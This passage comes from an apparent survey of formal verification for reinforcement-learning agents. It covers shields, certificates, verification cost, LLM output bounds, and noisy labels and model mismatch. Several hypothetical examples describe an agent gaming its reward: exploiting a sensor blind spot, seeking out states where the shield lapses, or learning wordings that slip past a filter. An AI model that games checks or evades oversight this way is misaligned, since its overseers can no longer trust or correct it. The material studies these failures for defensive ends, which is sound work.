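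REVEL pairs a neural network policy f with a simpler policy g, which divides the state space into regions and uses a linear rule in each. It verifies only g. The proof yields an invariant φ, a set of states that includes every starting state and no unsafe ones. From any state in φ, g keeps the agent in φ, even in the worst case that the model of the environment allows. The agent takes the action f chooses if every state it could lead to is in φ, and otherwise follows g.

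This combination is a shield, but one that improves during training. REVEL repeats three operations:

- **Lift.** It trains a network to imitate g.
- **Update.** It improves the network by reinforcement learning, while g and φ prevent violations.
- **Project.** It searches for a new g that behaves as much like the improved policy as possible and is still provably safe.

To project, REVEL splits one of g's regions in two and fits a new linear rule to each half. Before each small adjustment to a rule, it proves that a range of similar rules is safe, and it keeps the adjusted rule within that range. It never has to compute the full set of safe policies.

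Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten tasks, including driving, avoiding obstacles and following another car. Each task had a safety property that had to hold for a limited time, including during training. They compared REVEL with DDPG, a standard algorithm, whose reward included a penalty for violations, and with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits violations on average. DDPG and CPO both violated the safety property in eight of the ten tasks. On the pendulum task, CPO averaged 9,906 violations per run.

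REVEL's policies performed about as well as DDPG's or better on seven tasks. They also beat a version of REVEL with a fixed shield on four. In the car-following task, the agent with the fixed shield slowed down early, and the DDPG and CPO agents crashed into the lead car. REVEL's agent closed the gap faster than the one with the fixed shield and still braked in time.

Updating g took 87% of the computing time on average across eight tasks. In the slowest task, updating g took nearly eight hours, compared with 72 minutes for the network. In the pendulum and car-following tasks, which had simpler safety properties, updating g took less than two minutes.

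REVEL's learning guarantee is weaker when the reward favours a forbidden behaviour. The update step treats the network's choices as though they always took effect, and Anderson and colleagues show that the resulting error can grow as g overrides the network more often. If the network kept choosing actions that would tip the bin, g would override it constantly. The bin would stay upright, but the theory would guarantee little about how good the final policy was.

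### VEL-infinity: tasks that repeat forever

A verifier can't follow an endless run directly because its bounds loosen at each step. *Deductive Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Infinite Horizon Tasks* (Wang and Zhu, 2025) solves this with VEL-infinity, which verifies a finite cycle and proves that the agent can repeat it.

Suppose a car has to shuttle between hilltops A and B forever. VEL-infinity divides the task into two legs. It proves that from every state in a set around A, the first leg brings the car into a set around B within a fixed number of steps. It then proves that the second leg brings the car back. If every state where the second leg can end lies inside the set where the first leg starts, the car can repeat the cycle forever. For a cleaning robot, such a proof could establish G F clean, "the floor is clean again and again".

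For each leg, VEL-infinity first trains a neural network with a reward based on the distance to the target set and on any violation of the safety condition. It then replaces the network with a policy that is easier to verify, which uses a different linear rule at each time step:

action at step t = wₜ · state + bₜ.

The method fits wₜ and bₜ to match the network as closely as possible while requiring that the resulting linear policy pass verification. In a task with nine rooms, the network for one leg hit a wall, but the linear policy fitted to it passed verification. The states in which a leg can end then become the starting set for training the next leg.

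Wang and Zhu tested VEL-infinity in six simulated environments on eight specifications, such as circling through rooms without touching the walls and flying a drone between three points. It produced a verified policy for all eight. They compared it with five methods that provide no proofs, using a score that counts visits to the goal states and gives later visits less weight. VEL-infinity needed the fewest training steps in all but one task. DiRL, which also trains a policy for each leg, needed about ten times as many. DiRL can't handle endless tasks, so it had to train on five repetitions of the cycle, whereas VEL-infinity can reuse a verified leg. The number of training steps grew linearly when the drone's route grew from three legs to six.

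This comparison counts environment steps but not verification time. VEL-infinity also requires a known model with bounded disturbances and supports only part of LTL: reaching goals in order, choosing between tasks, avoiding unsafe states and repeating.

### Certificates

A certificate is a function of the state whose values prove a property. With a certificate, the verifier only has to check single steps, so its bounds don't loosen as the run gets longer.

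A barrier function B is a certificate for safety. In its simplest form, it must meet three conditions:

- B is at most 0 in every starting state.
- B is greater than 0 in every unsafe state.
- If B is at most 0 in one state, it is at most 0 in the next.

A run that starts at or below 0 therefore stays there and never reaches an unsafe state. For the robot approaching the stairs at distance d and speed v, a suitable function is

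B = 1 + v(v − 1)/2 − d.

If the robot has fallen, d is 0 or less, so B is at least 1. If a moving robot brakes, its speed becomes v − 1 and its distance becomes d − (v − 1), which leaves B unchanged. A stopped robot stays where it is. So if B is at most 0 at the start, a robot that always brakes never falls.

A Lyapunov function is a certificate for stability. It is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else, and it decreases at every step.

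When outcomes are random, no policy may be perfectly safe, but a supermartingale can bound the risk. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, define a function V which proves that a policy reaches a target without entering an unsafe state, with probability at least p. It must meet four conditions:

- V is never negative.
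- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- In every state outside the target where V is at most 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V after the next step is lower by at least some fixed ε > 0.

The proof uses the classical result that if a quantity is never negative and its expected value never rises, its chance of ever reaching a level λ is at most its starting value divided by λ. Here the starting value is at most 1 and λ is 1/(1 − p), so the risk of reaching the dangerous level is at most 1 − p. The fixed decrease ε ensures that the run eventually reaches either the target or the dangerous level.

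Suppose a robot starts in cell 1 of a corridor, with its dock in cell 0 and a staircase in cell 5. It always drives towards the dock, but its wheels slip, so at each step it moves one cell towards the dock with probability 0.8 and one towards the stairs with probability 0.2. Let V be 1/3 at the dock and triple with each cell towards the stairs, so that it is 1 at the start and 81 at the stairs. From cell 2, where V is 3, the expected next value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.6. V also decreases in expectation from cells 1, 3 and 4. With p = 0.98, the dangerous level is 50, and V exceeds it at the stairs. The robot therefore reaches the dock safely with probability at least 98%. The true probability is about 99.7%, so the certificate is valid but conservative.

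Finding V by hand is rarely possible when the policy is a neural network, so Žikelić and colleagues train a second network to represent it. The verifier checks V on a grid of states. To cover the gaps between grid points, it requires V to decrease by slightly more at each point, with the extra margin based on how quickly the functions involved can change. States that fail the check go into the training data for the next round.

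Unlike Trainify's, these counterexamples change the policy directly. Training pushes the policy and V towards meeting the conditions, and this stage has no task reward that could favour a hack. The final check is still essential. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) points out that methods which learn certificates from data without verifying them provide no rigorous guarantee.

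Žikelić and colleagues limited each run to three hours and proved success probabilities of at least 93.3% for a simple two-dimensional system, 92.1% for a pendulum and 90.4% for collision avoidance. An adaptation of an earlier type of certificate gave lower bounds of 83.4% and 47.9% for the first two and failed on the third.

Their second experiment compares verifying after training with verifying during it. They started with three poorly trained policies. Searching for a certificate while keeping the policies fixed failed for all three. When they let training change the policies as well, they proved 96.7% for the two-dimensional system and 80.9% for collision avoidance. The attempt on the pendulum failed again, so the method still needs a reasonable starting policy.

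### What the loop adds to a shield

Trainify, VEL-infinity and certificates can all produce a policy with its own proof, so the agent doesn't need a shield in use. REVEL is the exception, because its network is safe only in combination with g and φ. The loop can also prove that the agent will reach its goal, whereas a shield can only keep success possible. A proof that the robot will clean the floor rules out both standing still and tipping endlessly before the job is done.

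The loop also narrows the verifier's task, because it has to check only what the current policy does, whereas a shield has to cover anything the agent might choose. But any later update to the policy requires a new proof, and apart from REVEL, these methods don't prevent accidents during training.

None of these experiments was designed to test a reward that favours the forbidden behaviour. Wang and Zhu built their rewards from the specification, as did Žikelić and colleagues when they trained their starting policies. The results show that the loop can turn roughly compliant policies into provably compliant ones, but they are weaker evidence that it can overcome a reward for violating the specification.

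### What a failed proof means

A verifier can prove the property, find a real violation, or run out of time without doing either. Only a real violation shows that the policy is bad. An inconclusive result may come from loose bounds, as in the example where x stays between 0.4 and 0.5 but the verifier can't rule out negative values.

When bounds can neither prove nor disprove a condition, the usual response is to split the states into smaller cells and try again, as *VeRecycle* (2025) does. Trainify splits cells without checking whether a counterexample is real. False alarms therefore add rounds of training, but they don't invalidate the final proof.

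*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated car whose controller behaved safely in 1,000 test runs. The verifier still found a possible violation after three steps. The paper's tool, ReachECO, repaired the controller in 42 seconds by changing its action in 39 cells, and the repaired controller passed verification. The test runs had almost never visited several of the changed cells, so the original failure may have been a rare accident that testing missed, or one that the verifier's bounds allowed but that could not actually happen.

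ReachECO looks for a safer action in the cell where the proof failed instead of retraining the policy, because retraining can introduce new failures elsewhere. If it finds none, it goes back one step and looks again, because a car already going too fast may be unable to avoid a collision. In a cruise-control task, ReachECO repaired all five controllers that Kresse and colleagues had trained. Fine-tuning with another tool for 200,000 more steps did not make any of the controllers completely safe in tests.

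Such repairs are promising against reward hacking because they replace the learned action directly, regardless of the reward. In the cruise-control task, however, they increased the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861, so reward and safety did not conflict there. ReachECO can also fail to find a repair, but a safe controller may still exist because the search is limited by the tool's bounds and the alternative actions it tries.

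## How the cost of verification grows

Premise 3 is that a computer can carry out the check on systems of useful size. The check was easy for the room with the bin, which has 14 states, and the formula G ¬tip, whose automaton has two. But the computation required grows with the number of facts that describe the environment, the length of the formula and the size of the network that chooses the actions. In the worst case, it grows exponentially or faster with each of these.

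### States, formulas and networks

Every yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states. Suppose the robot looks after a house with 30 spots, each either clean or dirty. The model then has 2³⁰ states, or about 1.07 billion, before it includes the robot's position. A model checker that examines a million states per second needs about 18 minutes for 30 spots and about 36 years for 50. Engineers call this state explosion. It also occurs with measurements such as position and speed. A grid with 100 values per measurement has 10,000 cells for two measurements and a trillion for six.

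Longer formulas can need much larger automata. Standard methods often require a deterministic automaton, which has exactly one next state for each set of labels it reads. In the worst case, its size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, roughly 2 to the power 2ⁿ for length n.

Suppose the robot may open the door only to a visitor whose badge it has registered earlier, and badge numbers have n bits. A formula can express this with one clause per bit, each comparing the badge at the door with an earlier one. But the automaton has to record which of the 2ⁿ possible badges have appeared so far, so it needs a separate state for every possible set of badges. It needs at least 256 states for three-bit badges and about 4.3 billion for five-bit badges.

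Synthesis means constructing a policy that satisfies the formula whatever the environment does. For LTL, this problem is complete for doubly exponential time, which means that algorithms can solve it within that time but none can do fundamentally better on every formula. Synthesizing a shield avoids much of this computation because shields handle only safety properties, but it still requires exploring the whole game. Delgrange argues that synthesis is impractical in open-ended environments because it needs an explicit finite model and an exhaustive search of it.

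If the policy is a neural network, verifying it takes further computation. ReLU units, like the one in the earlier bounding example, either pass on a value or replace it with 0. Once we know which each unit does, the network is a linear function and is easy to check, but n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations, called activation patterns. Deciding whether some input violates a property is NP-complete, which means that a violating input can be confirmed quickly, but known exact methods can take exponential time to find one or show that none exists.

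A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), shows why verification is difficult. It translates logic puzzles with up to 100 yes-or-no variables into small ReLU networks, so a verifier that always answered quickly could solve all such puzzles quickly.

When the verifier runs inside training, the total verification time is the time per check multiplied by the number of policies it has to check. At 100 seconds per check, verifying a million successive updates would take more than three years.

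### What verifiers have proved about networks

Verifiers often do far better than the worst case. One standard test uses 45 networks that tell aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 ReLU units, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, activation patterns. In the original experiments, some checks took days and others never finished. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers settled all 186 questions about these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. They can do this because verifiers can use bounds to show that many units stay on or stay off for every input being checked, and then split cases only on the other units.

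The competition has taken place every year since 2020. In 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, it had 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in its main track. The 2026 main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This percentage depends heavily on the choice of questions, since nearly a third came from a single benchmark of tiny text classifiers. The winner's results on individual benchmarks are more informative:

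| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller with stability certificate | 275 | The certificate's conditions hold throughout a region of states | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Controllers with safety certificates | 1,000 to 4,000 | The certificate's conditions hold in every state | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | The advice is acceptable over a range of situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
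| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to an image don't change its classification | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Small changes to an image don't change its classification | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Specified pixel changes don't make it misclassify an image | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The largest network in the table, VGGNet16, has some of the narrowest properties. Each proof about it covers only one photograph and a limited set of changes to it, from changing a single pixel to slightly changing all 150,528 input values. A proof of G ¬tip has to cover every state the robot can reach, so it is closer to the proofs in the first two rows, where the networks have at most about 4,000 parameters.

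The vision transformers are small because their designers cut them to two or three layers to make verification feasible. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 questions about them, but a faulty proof would probably go unnoticed. The organisers accept a proof unless another verifier finds a counterexample, and the designers had already removed most images with known counterexamples. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks for incorrect answers or missing counterexamples, which is another reason to doubt its result.

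The difficulty of verification depends on more than network size. One benchmark makes networks harder to verify by rewriting them so that they compute exactly the same function but have more units that could be either on or off. Training can make networks easier to verify, but it doesn't remove the problem. The organisers describe six image classifiers trained specifically to be verifiable. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 6.6% of questions about one of them and 14.3% of questions about a wider version. For another pair, widening made almost no difference.

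### Language models are thousands of times larger

VGGNet16 is slightly larger than the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, more than 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16.

Even GPT-2 is too large for current verifiers to handle whole, so *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) checks it one layer at a time, and its proofs do not cover the text that GPT-2 writes. Researchers often approximate part of a layer with a second network that is easier to interpret. The paper bounds the largest difference between the two when synonyms replace words in a sentence. In an early layer, the bound for one type of approximating network was below 1, similar to the changes that the synonyms caused in GPT-2's own internal values. In later layers, the difference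 was much larger.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies findings about single attention layers of GPT-2. For very small changes to the internal values, its method certified 47.9% of one type of query about the second layer. CROWN, a bounding technique that α,β-CROWN builds on, certified 0.2% of the same queries.

Proofs about much larger models exist, but each covers only one prompt. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) compute bounds on the probability that a model's response passes an automatic check, such as containing no private data. They tested models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

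BEAVER can handle such models because it only runs them, without analysing their internals. It gets the exact probability of each possible next token (a word or word fragment) and always extends the most probable unresolved response. Suppose the finished responses that pass the check have a total probability of 0.62, those that fail have 0.05, and the remaining 0.33 is unresolved. The true probability of passing is then between 0.62 and 0.95. If the owner requires at least 0.99, this already proves that the prompt is too risky. BEAVER identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a verifier based on random sampling with the same budget.

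Proving that a prompt is safe takes more work, because the passing responses found so far must have a total probability of at least 0.99. If the model gives every token in a response a probability of 0.9, a particular 50-token response has a probability of about 0.005, and a particular 1,000-token response about 10⁻⁴⁶. For long responses, reaching 0.99 therefore quickly requires too many responses to list. An agent that writes software produces much longer outputs than this, and its actions change its environment.

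### Longer formulas and harder tasks

For properties of whole runs, Manganaris and colleagues group verification methods for robot policies by the formulas they support:

| Method | Formulas | Typical requirements | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete abstraction | All of LTL | A finite model with known dynamics | High |
| Reachability analysis | Combinations of "always" and "eventually", such as F clean ∧ G ¬tip | Usually an accurate model, though some versions learn from simulation | Moderate |
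| Certificates | Staying in a safe region or settling at a target | Sometimes only sample transitions | Lowest |

The formula G(dirty → F clean), which requires the robot to clean up after every new mess, normally belongs in the first row. The methods that need less computation also have limits. Manganaris and colleagues report that researchers have mostly demonstrated one major type of reachability analysis on small simulated systems such as quadrotors and simplified cars. Another type works on a grid, so the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of measurements. Many tools handle only fairly simple networks, while robot developers increasingly use transformers and diffusion models.

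Some researchers train one agent to follow any formula it receives, which avoids synthesising or training a new policy for each formula. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) tested five such methods. In one task, a simulated robot had to visit coloured zones in a certain order while avoiding others. The finite tasks used both formulas like those in training and unfamiliar ones. The last column is for endless tasks, in which the robot had to keep returning to certain zones.

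| Method | Success, familiar formulas | Success, unfamiliar formulas | Violations, unfamiliar formulas | Violations, endless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 58% | 4% | 40% | not tested |
| GCRL-LTL | 85% | 63% | 11% | 46% |
| RAD-embeddings | 92% | 69% | 15% | not tested |
| DeepLTL | 84% | 71% | 13% | 34% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% | 96% | 1% | 4% |

In a grid world, success rates generally fell as formulas required more goals in sequence or listed more places to avoid. Tasks for several robots were also harder. GenZ-LTL succeeded in 80% of runs when each robot had its own task, but in 69% when they had to reach zones together. It had trained with only one robot, so these results may underestimate its ability.

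GenZ-LTL had the fewest violations because it treats prohibitions as hard constraints during training, while GCRL-LTL and DeepLTL use adjustable thresholds. But GenZ-LTL still violated the formula in 4% of endless runs. Manganaris and colleagues note that agents of this type give up formal soundness for versatility. They follow more formulas than a verified policy could, but they don't guarantee that the forbidden behaviour won't occur.

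### Verifying a small filter

If a small filter, such as a shield, can block every forbidden action, the owner can verify only the filter, even when the agent is a network with a trillion parameters.

The competition included chatbot filters, each with about 4,000 parameters, that recognise messages such as medical questions or questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. A separate, larger network first converts each message into 30 numbers. The verifier then tries to prove that the filter gives the right answer at every point in a box that contains a sentence and its generated paraphrases. Two verifiers settled all 1,080 cases within the limit of 20 seconds per case, but proved only 418 and refuted the other 662. Some of the counterexamples may not match any real sentence, since a box also contains points between the paraphrases.

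This approach removes the work of verifying the agent's network, but not of modelling its environment. A shield for the house with 30 spots still leads to state explosion if its formula depends on all 30. The chatbot filters don't need a model of the environment, but their proofs don't cover the network that converts messages into numbers, so a new wording could produce numbers outside every verified box. If an agent receives more reward when a forbidden message gets through, training will favour wordings that the filter misses.

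### Combining proofs of parts

Engineers usually verify a large system in parts. Suppose the house has ten rooms with three spots each. One model of the whole house has 2³⁰ states, but ten separate room models have eight states each, or 80 in total. To combine the proofs, the engineer writes a contract for each room that states what the room's controller may assume about the other rooms and what it guarantees in return.

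When the parts of a system interact little, checking each part against its own contract avoids the multiplication of states that causes state explosion. But someone has to find contracts that are strong enough to imply the overall property and weak enough for each part to satisfy. Manganaris and colleagues report that researchers have used such contracts for systems with several agents, but not yet at the scale practical robots require.

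Nobody designed contracts between the layers of a trained network, so a proof for GPT-2 would need to carry bounds through every layer, and these bounds tend to loosen along the way. Ladner and Althoff propose this kind of proof as a long-term goal. For now, they build a separate input set for each layer from examples, so their proofs for individual layers don't combine into one for the whole model.

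### Accepting statistical guarantees

Testing with random samples avoids all of this exponential growth in computation. To show with 95% confidence that an agent violates a formula in fewer than one run in a million, the owner needs about three million independent runs without a violation, regardless of the network's size. Wadhwa and colleagues combine sampling with proof by checking each sampled prompt with BEAVER. For every model and task they tested, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial prompts were risky.

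For many uses, a guarantee like this is good enough, and it may be the only practical option for a large model. But detecting rare violations still takes many samples, and an agent that violates the formula once in a million runs could do so every day if it completes a million runs a day. The guarantee also assumes that the test runs come from the same distribution as real use. If training continues, the agent may learn to seek out situations that offer more reward but were rare in the tests.

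### Letting AI write the proofs

In 2026, AI systems produced long machine-checked proofs in mathematics. This strengthens the case for verification, because the bounds above describe the worst case, and an inventive prover can sometimes replace an enormous search with a short argument. For example, 31 robots can't each have their own charger if there are only 30. Counting proves this in one line, but a common type of logic solver that splits cases needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of chargers. The barrier function for the robot near the stairs is another short argument, since it covers every distance from the edge at once.

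AI provers could therefore reduce the work of finding contracts, invariants and certificates, particularly for environments and ordinary code that people designed to have a clear structure. It's less clear that they would help as much with trained networks. A statement about a network depends on millions or billions of learned parameters and may have no short proof, in which case a prover would have to go through the cases like any other verifier.

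The prospects for verification would improve if researchers could describe what parts of a network compute. A prover could then analyse the simpler description and add a bound on how far the network departs from it. Ladner and Althoff show that training can tighten such bounds. In one layer of GPT-2, it reduced the verified difference between the model and its simpler substitute by about 90%. But this result covers only one layer of a small model, and the bound applies to internal values rather than behaviour.

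AI has already reduced the programming work needed to build verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used the coding agent Claude Code to create Vibecheck in two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition. It settled 3,108 main-track questions, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN, and received no penalties. However, Vibecheck relies mostly on established techniques for bounding outputs and splitting cases, so it does not slow the growth in the number of cases.

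Machine-checked proofs would also help catch errors in the verifiers. In the main track, the organisers penalised 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The organisers' long-term goal is to require a proof whenever a verifier reports that a property holds. A separate program could then catch a faulty verifier by checking its proof, but if the proof consists of a billion cases, the program would have to check them all.

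## When the model or the labels are wrong

Premise 4 is that the model and the labels used in the check match the world. A proof of G ¬tip shows that no run in the model ever makes the label *tip* true. Even if the proof is correct, the real bin can still tip over if the label stays false when the bin falls, or if the real robot can do something that the model leaves out.

### A sensor with a blind spot

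Suppose the label *tip* comes from a sensor in the robot's gripper that registers when the arm tilts the bin. If the robot turns too sharply and knocks the bin over with its body, the sensor registers nothing, so the automaton for G ¬tip stays in "fine". If the robot can spill and re-collect dirt this way every two steps, it gets as much reward as it would by tipping the bin with its arm.

Ordinary testing could easily miss the danger. Imagine that a robot acting at random tips the bin 1,000 times, 990 times with its arm and 10 times with its body. The sensor detects every arm tip but no body tips, so its 99% detection rate looks good. The owner then adds a shield that blocks the arm movements and trains the robot for reward. Only tips with the body can still earn points, so the robot learns to repeat those. The sensor now misses every tip, even though it hasn't changed, because training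 moves the policy towards whichever errors earn reward.

Random errors are harder to exploit. If the sensor had an independent 1% chance of missing each tip, it would have a one-in-a-million chance of missing three in a row, so it would soon detect a robot that kept tipping. Random false alarms are a different problem, because a single wrong reading can determine whether a whole run satisfies a formula. With a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each step, the automaton has a 63% chance of reaching "broken" within 1,000 steps even if nobody touches the bin.

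### Experiments with uncertain labels

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, studied agents that have to estimate labels from incomplete observations. In one task, a simulated car collects a package and drives home, where it receives a penalty if it has crossed a red light. The car's only camera faces forward, so the car can't see the light if it reverses into the junction.

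One version of the agent treated its best guess about each label as fact. The light was usually not red, so when the agent couldn't see it, its best guess was that it hadn't broken the rule. It learned to reverse through the junction, even on red.

Another version kept a probability for each state of the reward machine and updated it at every step, as though each reading were fresh evidence. This agent waited for the green light, but it failed in a kitchen task. It started in the hall and had to make sure that three chores were done before leaving the house. Each chore had a one-in-three chance of being done already, which the agent could check only by entering the kitchen. In the hall, it counted the same one-in-three chance again at every step, so after t steps its estimate for each chore was 1 − (2/3)ᵗ. After ten steps this is 98% for each chore and 95% for all three, while the true probability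 for all three is 1 in 27, about 4%. The agent wandered around outside the kitchen and left the chores undone.

These failures resemble reward hacking, but the agents gained nothing from them. Li and colleagues computed the training rewards from the true labels and prove that, in this case, the choice of estimator doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. The bad estimates only made good behaviour harder to learn. A robot that keeps learning in a real home may have no true labels, so its rewards would have to come from the estimates. If the reward were proportional to the estimated probability of success, an agent that waited in the hall for ten steps and then left would receive 95% of the reward for a clean kitchen.

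*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) presents Prob-IRM, a method that learns a reward machine from noisy labels. At each step, the agent's basic reward is the increase in its estimated probability of having completed the task, minus any increase in its estimated probability of having failed. In one of the paper's examples, an agent stands on a spot that may hold a coffee machine. After one reading, it is 65% confident that it has collected coffee. Two more identical readings raise this to 96%, although they contain no new information. If collecting coffee were the whole task, the agent would earn an extra 0.31 for standing still. Parac and colleagues report that this flaw had little effect in their experiments.

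Prob-IRM was tested in a grid-shaped office and in a continuous world of moving coloured balls, with sensors that were right 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. An earlier method that assumes perfect labels did well in the office with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones. Prob-IRM solved all three office tasks at 90%, and at 80% it struggled only with the hardest, visiting four places in order. Its performance at 80% held up for sequences of up to three places, slipped at four and collapsed at five. The chance of recording a successful run without label errors falls exponentially with the run's length, so the learner had too few clean examples.

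They also found that even a correct specification can work badly with noisy labels. When all the relevant sensors in the coffee task were noisy, agents with a correct handmade reward machine did worse than agents with a machine that Prob-IRM had learned. At every step, the handmade machine assigned a small probability to the agent having fetched and delivered the coffee. These probabilities added up until some runs ended before the agent had done the work. In the learned machine, they built up more slowly.

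Both papers depend on reliable information from outside the sensors. Prob-IRM assumes the agent knows for certain whether each run succeeded, failed or stopped midway. The best estimator Li and colleagues tested predicts the reward machine's state from the agent's whole history, and agents that used it performed nearly as well as agents that saw the true labels. But the estimator was trained on 2,000 correctly labelled episodes per task. The owner of the robot with the faulty gripper sensor has no such records, because nobody knows about the tips the sensor missed.

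For a prohibition, the owner can at least require positive evidence that the robot is complying. The formula G ¬tip holds as long as the gripper registers nothing. The owner can replace it with the stricter formula G upright, where the label *upright* is true only while a camera shows the bin standing. The robot then violates the formula as soon as the camera no longer shows the bin. The camera can also make mistakes, but the robot no longer benefits from keeping the bin out of view.

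### Detecting that the model is wrong

The model can be incomplete even when every label is correct. The table of safe speeds for the robot near the staircase is valid only if the wheels grip. If the floor is polished and the robot slides, it can fall even while following the table exactly.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) combines a proof with a check on whether the proof still applies. The method starts with a model, which gives the equations of motion and the actions a controller may take in each state, and a computer-checked proof that any controller limited to those actions stays safe. A tool then derives two tests to run while the agent acts. The controller monitor checks whether the proof covers an action. The model monitor checks whether the latest change of state, given the action taken, fits the equations.

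As long as the model monitor passes, the agent may choose only verified actions, as with a shield. When the monitor fails, the agent may choose any action, because a proof about the wrong model is no reason to prefer the verified ones.

Fulton and Platzer tested this on a simulated car that follows another. They trained each agent for 100,000 steps, then ran its policy from 12,848 starting states. In the second environment, a disturbance missing from the model had a 5% chance of shortening the gap between the cars by two units.

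| Environment | Agent | Crashed | Fell behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the model | Monitored | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Matches the model | Ordinary Q-learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Random disturbances | Monitored | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Random disturbances | Ordinary Q-learning | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitored agent almost never crashed, even when the model was slightly wrong. But from 96% of the starting states it lost the car ahead, so these policies weren't much use.

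### What is still guaranteed after a departure

The safety theorem assumes that the model describes the environment accurately, so it guarantees nothing once the environment departs from the model. How much this matters depends on the robot's safety margin. At distance 7 and speed 3, a robot that brakes to speed 2 should end up at distance 5. If it slides to distance 4 instead, the monitor detects the error and the robot still has room to stop. At distance 2 and speed 2, the table specifies braking to speed 1, which should leave the robot at distance 1. If it slides this time, it falls down the stairs before the monitor detects the error.

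The guarantee can resume only if the robot is in a state that satisfies the proof's invariant and the model is accurate from then on. Until then, the agent relies on what it has learned. Fulton and Platzer tried rewarding the agent, during a departure from the model, for returning to behaviour that fits it. This reduced the number of crashing states from 3 to 2 when the probability of a disturbance was 5%, from 18 to 16 at 25%, and from 41 to 34 at 50%. The differences are small, and Fulton and Platzer describe their experiments as preliminary.

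Allowing any action after a departure is especially risky when a forbidden action can increase the reward. If one patch of floor is slippery and each slip lets the robot take any action on the next step, the robot can slip, tip the bin and put the dirt back, gaining a point every three steps. This gives a higher reward than normal cleaning, so a good learner would seek out the slippery patch. The disturbances in the car experiment were random, so the agent could not cause them. A fixed fallback, such as stopping and alerting the owner, would remove the incentive, although stopping is not always safe for a car in traffic.

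### Staying safe under several models

A designer who isn't sure which model is right can verify several. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019), the agent takes only actions that are safe under every model that still fits the data. After each step, it discards the models the result contradicts.

Suppose the floor near the stairs is either dry or so slippery that the robot slides one extra cell on every move. At speed 3, the robot needs to be at least 4 cells from the edge if the floor is dry and 6 if it is slippery, so at first it must stay at least 6 cells away. If it then moves without sliding, it can rule out the slippery model and use the 4-cell minimum.

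Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent stays safe as long as one of the initial models is accurate, because the data never contradict that model and the agent never takes an action that model rules out. A variant of the method prefers actions that would expose wrong models. With probability 1, it eventually discards every wrong model, provided that in every state some action that is safe under all the models would expose each wrong one.

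If the robot slides two extra cells, both models are wrong and the agent discards them. The algorithm as written then allows every action, because it has no model left with which to rule any out. A designer would need to add a rule for this case.

Fulton and Platzer build the initial set using rules that change a model and its proof together. One rule adds a disturbance to the equations and widens the controller's safety margins to match. Another replaces a stationary obstacle with one that moves in a circle. In a car-following test, an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration and changed from episode to episode. The new method had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, while their 2018 method had 204. The test covers only the case where the true model is in the set, and doesn't show how a designer can make sure that it is. Fulton and Platzer also translated the monitors into Python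 by hand, which left a small gap between the proof and the program.

### Carrying uncertainty into the guarantee

A list of models is a crude way to describe an unknown quantity such as the strength of a train's brakes. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, leave such quantities as symbols in the proof. Their train has to stop before a certain point on the track. When the controller commands an acceleration u, the train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. If the strongest braking command is B, the train is certain to brake at a rate of at least

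b = (lower bound on θ) × B − (upper bound on φ),

so from speed v it needs at most v²/2b to stop. The proof holds for any correct bounds that make b positive, and the agent can tighten them as it measures its own acceleration.

For example, suppose a train is travelling at 20 metres per second and B is 1 metre per second squared. If the only known bounds are that θ is at least 0.7 and φ is at most 0.2, then b is 0.5 and the shield must reserve 400 metres for braking. If measurements tighten those bounds to 0.9 and 0.05, b rises to 0.85 and the shield needs to reserve only about 235 metres.

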